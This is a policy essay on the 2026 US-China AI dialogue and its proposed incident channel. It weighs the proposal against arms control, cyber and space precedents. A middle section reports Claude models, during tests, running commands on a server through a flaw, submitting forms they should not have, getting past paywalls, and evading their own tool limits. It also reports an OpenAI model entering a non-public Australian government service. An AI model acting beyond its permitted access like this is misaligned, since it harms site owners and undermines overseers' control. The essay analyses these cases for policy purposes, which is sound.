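| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

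Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry nevertheless wrote "AI" every time.

Bessent uses "superintelligence" for models that companies are already testing and releasing, so the two governments appear to mean the same thing. In 2013 American and Russian negotiators had the opposite problem, and used one phrase to cover a real disagreement. Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at almost everything, which would exclude today's models. The name could therefore still cause trouble if officials ever write down which systems the channel covers.

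The governments differ more over where the dialogue might lead. According to the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, quoted by Lonergan, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they limit nobody's AI and include no means of verification. That classification is accurate, and the lack of limits and verification probably explains how officials could propose the channel on a Sunday and both leaders could accept it by the end of the week.

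### What Bessent said, and what he left out

Bessent described the dialogue's scope in a New York speech on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to a fuller copy of the report, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's September summary did not list these subjects, so they may be only an American agenda.

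Bessent said the channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such an alert would resemble a missile launch notice more than the cyber inquiries of 2013, since the sender would be reporting on its own side. But a government would usually learn of an AI incident afterward, from a private company, and the other government could not confirm the report by satellite.

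It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. Several Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might know nothing about it.

As of November 17, EconoTimes found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. The 2013 American and Russian announcement, by contrast, named the offices that would handle messages. The wording on incidents has become looser, from national security events in the September proposal to "serious" incidents in Bessent's November remarks.

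In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A recent case involving American websites suggests that those criteria would be hard to write.

### If the website had been Chinese

On October 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published a report on actions its Claude models had taken without permission during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four kinds. Some of the cases involved real websites run by federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it briefed the White House and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed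 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The site in such an incident could realistically belong to a foreign government. In June 2026, a model from the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

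Suppose instead that the site belonged to a Chinese province, and that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on its server.

Anthropic would presumably tell the White House about an incident, as it did in October, and someone in Washington would then decide whether to alert Beijing. Bessent's department would most likely send the alert and He Lifeng's staff would most likely receive it, because those two men handled the proposal, but neither government has confirmed this. Anthropic might also write directly to the province, as it did to the American agencies, in which case the province's technicians could hear about the incident before Beijing did.

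Suppose Claude runs the commands on July 1, the province notices them on July 3, and Anthropic finds them in its own records in September. For two months, Washington cannot alert Beijing because it doesn't know that anything happened. Beijing, having traced an intrusion to an American company and received no message, could reasonably conclude that Washington was hiding something. A channel meant only for reporting one's own incidents would not help here, because Beijing would need to be able to ask Washington about the intrusion.

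To support a claim that the intrusion was an accident, Anthropic could supply its time, the network address and the commands, and the province could compare them with its server's records. A match would show that the Americans knew about the intrusion but not that it was an accident, because American spies who had used Claude to break in could send the same message. The company's full record of the task it gave the model and each step the model took would be better evidence. But that record would also show a rival how the company tests its models, and Beijing could not be sure that nobody had edited it.

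All this assumes the incident was serious enough to report. The table applies three possible thresholds to the four kinds of behavior in Anthropic's report, as if each had involved a Chinese government site.

| What the model did | Real damage | Got past the site's restrictions | Could look like a state attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic flaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Submitted a sensitive form it should not have | Probably not | No | Only if the form could raise an alarm |
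| Reached data behind a token or a fee | No | Yes | Depends on the data |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool | No | No, the limits were the company's | No |

A threshold of real damage would have produced no alerts. A threshold of bypassing restrictions would have covered two of the four kinds, including cases as minor as reading a paywalled page. The third threshold best fits the purpose of a crisis channel, because the governments want to prevent a misreading. It is also the hardest to apply, since the sender has to guess how the incident looks to the other side. The same commands would be far more alarming on a server belonging to China's missile forces than on a province's website, and the company may not know whose server it was.

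### The November meetings in Shenzhen

The next exchange was due in November, but the governments had not announced a date by November 17. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC that they had talked about AI and agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

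The next day, Bessent made a broader claim. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The broader version would restrict those guns, but the narrower one would not. Both versions come from Bessent's description of a conversation, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same sentence.

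There is no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The governments may have held one quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation as one, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But the leaders spoke for an hour and also covered trade, farm goods and Iran, so they are unlikely to have settled who answers the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

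Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them later on November 19 for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, and the immunity of officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They did not mention AI, cyber operations or space.

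They also set no timetable. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, while Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. In a possibly encouraging sign, Xi's statement for the meeting left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it joins arms control, as Arms Control Today noted. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese were still answering his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

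AI had reportedly been on the agenda. Eight days earlier, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources who said officials from the three countries were concentrating on subjects where they could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command. The Russian state outlet Vesti relayed the story in *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений* (2026). Of the three possible results the sources mentioned, only a joint statement that nuclear war is unacceptable appeared in the declaration. The other two were an agreement on controlling AI in nuclear command and a ban on cyberattacks that use AI against nuclear command systems.

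Nobody has publicly explained why. The officials may have run out of time, one government may have objected, or the sources may have been wrong. The sources were right about the statement on nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that they knew the rest, because the five official nuclear powers had used the same wording in 2022 and it was easy to guess.

The reported ban on AI cyberattacks would have been an odd rule in any case, because an officer who finds an intruder in a command network usually can't tell whether a person or a program is directing it, and the two are equally dangerous. American and Russian experts had already proposed a ban on all intrusions into these networks, which would not require telling them apart.

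### Economic officials and nuclear officials

AI now comes up in two sets of talks led by different people. China's Commerce Ministry called the September meeting in New York the first AI dialogue under the US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials negotiate tariffs and rare earths. The Chinese text from September lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items and puts the planned military memorandum on crisis communication in a separate paragraph below the list.

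Any discussion of AI in nuclear command would fit better in the new three-way dialogue, which has no announced agenda. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, takes part in that dialogue but not in the AI one. The 2024 statement on human control therefore still does not cover Russia, and officials have not said where they would negotiate extending it.

There is a good case for having the economic officials handle AI talks. They meet often (the September consultations were their eighth round), and Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents. Beijing has repeatedly suspended military and nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan but has been much less willing to give up trade talks. An AI channel run by the Treasury might therefore survive a dispute that would close one run by the Pentagon.

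The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The tariff truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and chips are the main subject of American export controls and what Chinese AI companies need most. Washington has kept those controls out of the AI talks, but Beijing could still make its cooperation depend on them. So far it hasn't. Xi discussed AI with Trump at the Shenzhen meeting even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier.

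The more serious weakness is in handling AI incidents that also involve nuclear systems. If an American company's model, sent to test some other system, strayed into a Chinese network that carries missile warnings, this would count as an AI incident under the September agreement, so the alert might go from the Treasury to a vice premier's office. The people there might not know what the network does, and the army might be unwilling to tell them. But the officer watching the network would need the explanation within minutes to decide whether the intrusion was the start of an attack. Norway's 1995 launch notice got lost between two ministries in this way. Washington and Beijing could guard against this by requiring whoever receives an AI alert to pass it to the military at once, but they have not said whether they will.

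## What the cyber and space record predicts for AI

The table applies five questions to ten arrangements that governments made, or tried to make, for missile launches, satellites and computer networks.

| Case | What it covered | Could each side observe compliance? | Tied to nuclear limits? | Did it survive the next political break? | Did anyone use it when needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of verification satellites, 1972 | Satellites that check missile treaties | Destruction yes, jamming often not | Yes | Yes, until New START expired in 2026 | Both sides relied on it constantly |
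| Antisatellite talks, 1978–79 | Attacks on satellites | Partly | Informally, to SALT II | No | No agreement |
| Space group in Geneva, 1985–91 | Space weapons and missile defenses | Disputed | Yes | No break before 1991 | No agreement |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Two kinds of ballistic missile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, routinely |
| PPWT, 2008 and 2014 | Weapons in orbit | Mostly not | The CD packaged it with nuclear subjects | Still a draft | No agreement |
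| US–Russian cyber measures, 2013 | Serious cyber incidents | No | No | The NRRC link did, the working group did not | Once, in 2016 |
| US–China promise on theft, 2015 | Commercial hacking | Poorly | No | No | No record of a serious call on its hotline |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Eleven kinds of conduct | Sometimes, after long investigation | No | Yes | Governments cited them after attacks |
| US–Russian ransomware talks, 2021–22 | Criminal gangs | Yes, when police made arrests | No | No | Yes, for arrests |
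| Antisatellite test pledge, 2022 | One kind of test | Yes | No | So far | No known test since, perhaps for other reasons |

The ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The United States was either a party to each or its main opponent. The 2013 cyber measures used the link that already carried launch notices, so the survival of both is largely a single piece of evidence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the ransomware talks and the stability dialogue within weeks of each other. It makes more sense to count political breaks than agreements, and there have been about five: Afghanistan in 1979, Crimea in 2014, the trade war of 2018, Ukraine in 2022, and the disputes over Taiwan since 2022.

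Choosing only famous cases would distort the count further. Suppose there are 20 crisis links, of which 12 work and 8 fail. Reporters cover all 8 failures, because a minister refusing a call is news, but only 3 of the successes. A reader would see that 3 of the 11 reported links work and conclude that the success rate is 27%, when it is actually 60%. With treaties the bias probably runs the other way, since more people remember signed treaties than abandoned drafts.

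*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reduces this problem by listing failures alongside successes, starting with ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows. But classifying each case still requires judgment. The paper cites American and Soviet restraint on antisatellite weapons as a success without a treaty, yet both countries tested such weapons. The predictions that follow are tendencies, and each has at least one serious counterexample.

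### Channels come before limits

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline almost nine years before they first limited their missiles, and they agreed to notify each other of missile launches three years before START. In cyber, they set up communication links in 2013 but never agreed on limits. The United States and China are following the same order with AI. They will probably have a working incident channel, with named offices at each end, before they accept any cap on the models their companies may train or release.

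That doesn't mean limits will follow. Scharre and Lamberth argue that one success in arms control makes the next more likely, and they think the 1997 ban on land mines helped bring about the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The missile agreements fit this pattern, but cyber doesn't, because there is still no limit on cyber weapons thirteen years after the links began.

The antisatellite test pledge is the best evidence against this prediction. The United States limited its own testing in 2022, just after it suspended stability talks with Russia and while satellite operators had no direct line to each other. The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions also came almost two years before the AI incident channel.

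Neither promise required the governments that made it to give up anything they were planning. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, draws the general lesson from the naval talks of 1921–22, where governments largely formalized shipbuilding cuts they already had to make for budget reasons. She thinks such promises are still worth recording, since they may discourage others from pursuing the same weapons. The prediction therefore holds mainly for limits that would require governments to change their plans, while they can adopt other limits at any time.

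### Definitions stall treaties more than rules about visible acts

Russia's proposed bans on space weapons and information weapons both met disagreement over what counted as a weapon. The test pledge avoided this problem by naming one act that many countries can detect. A treaty on "military AI" would probably stall over definitions, as the Russian proposals did. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", and compare a ban on military AI to nineteenth-century armies promising not to use industrial technology. They see better prospects for rules on outward behavior, such as how unmanned warships should act near other ships.

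Governments have sometimes signed treaties with unsettled definitions. The ABM Treaty did not clearly cover lasers in orbit, but this caused no serious dispute for thirteen years. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions sounds simple, but its definition of the weapon is complicated. Among other exceptions, it permits a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms and meets several further conditions. Australia made sure that the exceptions covered one of its artillery shells.

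Governments could bargain over those exceptions because they knew which weapons they wanted to keep, but they mostly don't know that yet about AI. The cluster munitions ban is also weaker evidence about great powers, since the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules on a weapon's intended purpose rather than on technical details, which soon change. Their model is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. It helped that the ban was narrow and that armies could instead use lasers that dazzle temporarily. A general-purpose AI model has no such narrow purpose, because the same model can debug a bank's software or find a way into it. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking also depended on intent, and the former American diplomat Kimmel observes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that neither government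 trusts the other to judge intent.

### Tying AI to nuclear limits would probably delay both

Gorbachev got a treaty on intermediate-range missiles within ten months after he stopped making it conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defenses. In the Conference on Disarmament, members treated nuclear and space subjects as a package, which helped prevent negotiations on any of them. If Moscow or Beijing made rules on AI conditional on an agreement about warhead numbers or missile defenses, both sets of negotiations would likely take longer.

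The strongest counterexample is from May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and the first caps on offensive missiles on the same day, after the Americans had insisted on having both. The protection of verification satellites also depended on this linkage, because it was a clause in the nuclear agreements. Linkage worked then because each side wanted enough of the package to accept the rest, but it failed at Reykjavik because Reagan would not trade his missile defenses for anything.

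A similar trade involving AI is conceivable. Péczeli notes that Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster than the United States can, while the United States has the advantage in advanced chips. Each side has something the other wants to restrict. But Washington has refused to discuss its chip controls in the AI talks, and as long as it refuses, China would have about as much leverage in demanding to link the two as Gorbachev had at Reykjavik. Kimmel recommends leaving export controls in the economic talks that already deal with them.

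### Working groups stop first

Political disputes stopped US cyber working groups with Russia and China in 2014, and the US–Russia stability dialogue and ransomware talks in 2022. Kimmel adds that after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended unrelated talks on law enforcement and climate change. Meetings of the US–China AI dialogue would therefore be an obvious thing for either government to cancel in the next crisis, though an incident channel might continue.

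The AI channel between the United States and China might also stay open but go unanswered, as the telephone link between their defense ministries did during the 2023 balloon dispute. That is a serious counterexample because it involves the same two governments.

Refusing a minister's call sends a political message. The NRRC link is less exposed to such refusals because its duty officers exchange routine notices. An AI channel would probably survive better if it carried routine messages, such as monthly tests or notices of planned exercises, and if officials at each end had standing orders to acknowledge every message.

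### UN forums last longer and bind less

The General Assembly has voted on preventing an arms race in space every year since 1982, and the UN cyber talks continued while Russian and American officials had almost stopped meeting. Neither the votes nor the talks produced binding limits. The UN's work on AI weapons has started the same way. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces it from a UN expert's call for a moratorium in 2013 to an intergovernmental expert group that has met every year since 2017. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) describes global talks on military AI as deadlocked.

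The Outer Space Treaty shows that the UN can produce binding rules when the leading powers want them, but those powers have no comparable agreement about AI.

Governments can also leave a forum that requires consensus. In 1995 only 14 countries supported a ban on antipersonnel mines in the talks on conventional weapons, where any member could block an agreement. Canada and the other supporters then negotiated outside those talks, and 122 countries signed a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An AI treaty made this way would probably bind many countries but not the ones with the most advanced models.

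Whether an agreement is legally binding may matter less than diplomats assume. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has had little or no effect on whether agreements succeed, since governments broke legal bans on gas and on bombing undefended cities during the world wars but have respected some informal limits. In their view, governments hold back because they fear the other side will respond in kind. That works only if the other side can see the violation, which is often difficult with AI.

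### Where to begin

Several writers want to build confidence before attempting limits. Lonergan judges the US–China arrangements by whether they make each side's conduct more transparent and prevent accidental escalation, since they were never meant to change the balance of power. She thinks the two governments are competing for military advantage from AI but both worry about its role in nuclear decisions, though Beijing also considers risks to Communist Party rule. She finds Cold War history useful but expects both AI and current politics to create problems that did not arise then.

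*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the two capitals need "a habit of talking". The idea fits the record of the NRRC link, which officials use all the time. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts meet often to share research on testing models, without trading concessions. Prohibitions and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have regained some trust.

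The obvious risk is that postponed issues are never taken up, as happened in cyber. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) also warns that an arrangement limited to what both sides accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes. He thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious and that doing nothing would be worse.

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for a US–China dialogue by feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in such talks, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial exchanges. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

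This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and Kimmel found most of the participants through personal contacts. But the participants who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic, and their views on feasibility deserve extra weight.

Judging by their ratings and their views on value, both groups favored work on AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats and on misuse by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, likewise calls misuse by nonstate actors the most promising first topic. The ransomware arrests of 2022 support this view. Moscow acted against private criminals without admitting any fault of its own, and Beijing and Washington could do the same against a terrorist using AI.

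### Advancing AI and nuclear risk together

Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the treaty model of the superpower era is unlikely to work for three large nuclear powers. It also thinks efforts to reduce nuclear risk could "piggyback" on governments' interest in AI. Agreements on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than agreements on either alone.

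The Perry World House proposal is consistent with the prediction about linkage. Gorbachev made missile cuts conditional on limits to a separate weapons program, while Perry World House wants to find measures on AI inside nuclear forces, which could go ahead without any cut in warheads. The 2024 statement on human control is one such measure, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS suggests extending it to other nuclear powers, according to *China US Launch AI Dialogue*.

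If officials take up AI in the new dialogue among Washington, Beijing and Moscow, it would share an agenda with warhead numbers, and any of the three governments could hold back agreement on AI to gain leverage. A short, separate statement on AI would avoid this risk, and Kimmel's survey provides some support for attempting one.

### Doubts about arms control for AI

Péczeli thinks AI and cyber are mostly ill-suited to formal arms control, because civilians use the same technology, outsiders can't easily check compliance, and governments don't much want to limit themselves. She still favors informal measures, such as a promise not to hack another country's nuclear command systems. Informal measures are faster to negotiate and easier to revise than formal agreements, but also easier to abandon.

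R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk with China but sign nothing that limits American AI. The institute, a free-market think tank, supports crisis lines but fears that talks will drift toward binding limits. It cites Japan, which left the naval limits of the 1920s and built freely while its rivals were still organized around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Both problems would be worse with AI, in the institute's view, because nobody can measure an AI program the way inspectors once measured a ship's tonnage.

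The naval example is a weaker argument against arms limits than it seems. Péczeli notes that Britain and the United States did not build up to the treaty's limits. Their weakness in the 1930s therefore came partly from choices the treaty didn't require, although she also blames the treaty for encouraging wishful thinking. The biological weapons example is stronger, since a secret AI project would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. It is an argument against unverifiable limits, and the current US–China arrangements contain no such limits.

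*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) explains why governments rarely limit a weapon before anyone has it. Governments keep their progress secret, so the leading state can't tell how fast its rivals are catching up until the technology is nearly in use. It wants early limits only if it expects to lose its advantage soon. Canfil tests the argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and agreements since 1850. The argument may apply less to AI, because several Chinese developers publish their models, so American officials can measure the gap. But Washington would also have to believe the gap will close before it wanted limits, and President Trump talks about AI as a race that one country can win.

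At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It lists precedents for its articles but acknowledges that these show only that similar mechanisms are feasible and don't guarantee success with AI. Kimmel doubts that China would accept even a more modest deal to declare computing power and pause training by 2029, because Beijing may see such proposals as a way to hold it back.

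### Private developers

Governments built nuclear weapons and antisatellite missiles, while companies are building the leading AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists this among three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, along with AI's digital form and its speed. The role of companies is less new compared with cyber, where they already owned most networks and did much of the work of tracing attacks. But Washington does not control its AI companies the way governments controlled the missiles they negotiated over.

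Companies' role in building AI strengthens the prediction that governments will set up communication channels before they agree on limits. A government can pass on a company's report within days, but a promise about what the company may build might require a new law and a fight in Congress. The channel will also be only as fast as the company's reporting. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the two governments need the developers' expertise but should allow for the companies' own interests.

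Private development could also make definitions somewhat easier. Perry World House points out that companies' standards and testing methods are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without revealing a secret military program. A rule could name a published test and a score. Companies would then have an incentive to build models that score just below the limit, but that problem is more manageable than agreeing on what "superintelligence" means.

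### No launch and no debris

Missile treaty inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Researchers have no comparable measurement of what an AI system might do, and studies of models' internal workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

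Scharre and Lamberth warn that even if inspectors could establish what a system does today, its owner could install different software after they left. Copying software to a thousand drones takes much less effort than building a thousand missiles. A foreign government would also be unlikely to see how AI is used inside a nuclear command center.

This strengthens the expectation that treaties defining forbidden AI will stall. It also weakens the hope that states will agree on rules for behavior instead, because AI involves fewer visible acts to write rules about. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed that satellites stay 700 kilometers away from other countries' high-altitude satellites. Governments can measure that distance, but a computer network has no equivalent distance to measure.

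A few important acts involving AI are visible, however. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model for download, and the company can't withdraw the copies afterward, which makes publication a little like creating debris in orbit. A rule requiring developers to run certain tests before publishing would at least have a clear trigger. China would probably resist a strict rule, because its developers have gained users worldwide by publishing their models. The rule also wouldn't cover models that a company keeps for itself.

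### Accidents that no state intended

An AI agent may enter a foreign system without anyone having told it to, unlike the malware that an American official asked Moscow about, which a person had planted. *China US Launch AI Dialogue* quotes a Tsinghua expert who worries that such a malfunction could be misread as an attack, and who favors joint exercises and incident communication over a broad framework.

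A communication channel is more useful for handling unintended incidents than the 2016 election warning would suggest, because after a real accident the responsible government wants the other side to know the truth. Such incidents are closer to the nuclear accidents that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to report to each other, and this similarity strengthens the prediction that governments will start with channels.

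Frequent accidents would change how governments interpret each incident. Suppose Beijing traces 20 alarming intrusions a year to the United States, and 10 are deliberate. An official who knows only this would put the chance that the next one is deliberate at 50%. If stray AI agents then cause 80 more intrusions a year, the chance falls to 10%. Beijing would have less reason to panic over any one intrusion, but American spies could also more plausibly pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident.

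The extra incidents would give the channel regular traffic, which the 2013 cyber link never had, and might help it survive a break in political relations. But too many incidents would weaken the channel, because officials who receive several harmless alerts a week may stop reading them carefully.

### Checks on chips and data centers

AI models are software, but training and running the largest ones takes a great many specialized chips in large buildings, which arms controllers can count. They had nothing similar to count with cyber weapons, because a government needs only one computer to store the details of a Windows flaw it is keeping secret.

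*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a plan in which countries able to make AI chips would agree to build checking features into a significant share of their data center chips, then use them to show one another that they were following agreed rules. In this version of the plan, the hardware would not stop violations, but a government that broke the rules or refused to prove compliance would risk others doing the same. Scharre and Lamberth consider this kind of reciprocity essential.

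If it worked, this approach would weaken the prediction that definitions stall treaties, because a rule could refer to the amount of computation without defining "dangerous AI". It would also answer part of R Street's objection about tonnage. However, chips already in use lack the features, and each government would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed. Scharre and Lamberth add that better methods may reduce the computing power a given task requires. If the requirement halved every year, then after three years a data center could do work that would have required eight times as many chips at the start.

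Checks on chips are the most promising technical basis for limits on AI, but they are also the most likely to draw the talks into the trade dispute, which strengthens the prediction about linkage. Washington already restricts exports of the same chips to China, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for looser export controls in return for accepting inspections.

### Twenty-seven years and 3.6 months

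The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on information security in 1998 and approved a permanent body on the subject 27 years later. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its figure does not describe every ability.

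Even quick diplomacy looks slow on this scale. American and Russian officials took 28 months to negotiate their 2013 cyber measures. At METR's rate, time horizons would double almost eight times in that period, growing from one hour to about 220 hours. The UN's new cyber body reviews its working methods every five years, long enough for more than 16 doublings. Negotiators can't assume that the trend will last that long or that it will stop sooner.

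Perry World House considers the objection about speed overstated. Armed forces adopt technology slowly because they have to change training, doctrine and routines, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. This is a good answer to the objection for AI in nuclear command, where officers have every reason to be careful. It doesn't cover models that companies use long before any army adopts them, like the OpenAI model that entered the Australian health insurance service.

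AI's rapid development strengthens the prediction about UN forums, because a text that needs every government's consent will usually describe an earlier generation of AI. It also favors communication channels over detailed limits, since officials can change a message format faster than a treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who think formal verification is too hard also prefer transparency and confidence-building.

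A channel still needs some definition of a serious incident, and a fixed list written for today's agents would soon omit things that next year's agents can do. The American and Chinese officials who write the list could schedule regular meetings to revise it, perhaps every six months. The next dispute over Taiwan could prevent a meeting, so the two governments would also need to agree that, if this happens, the old list stays in force and officials keep answering messages.
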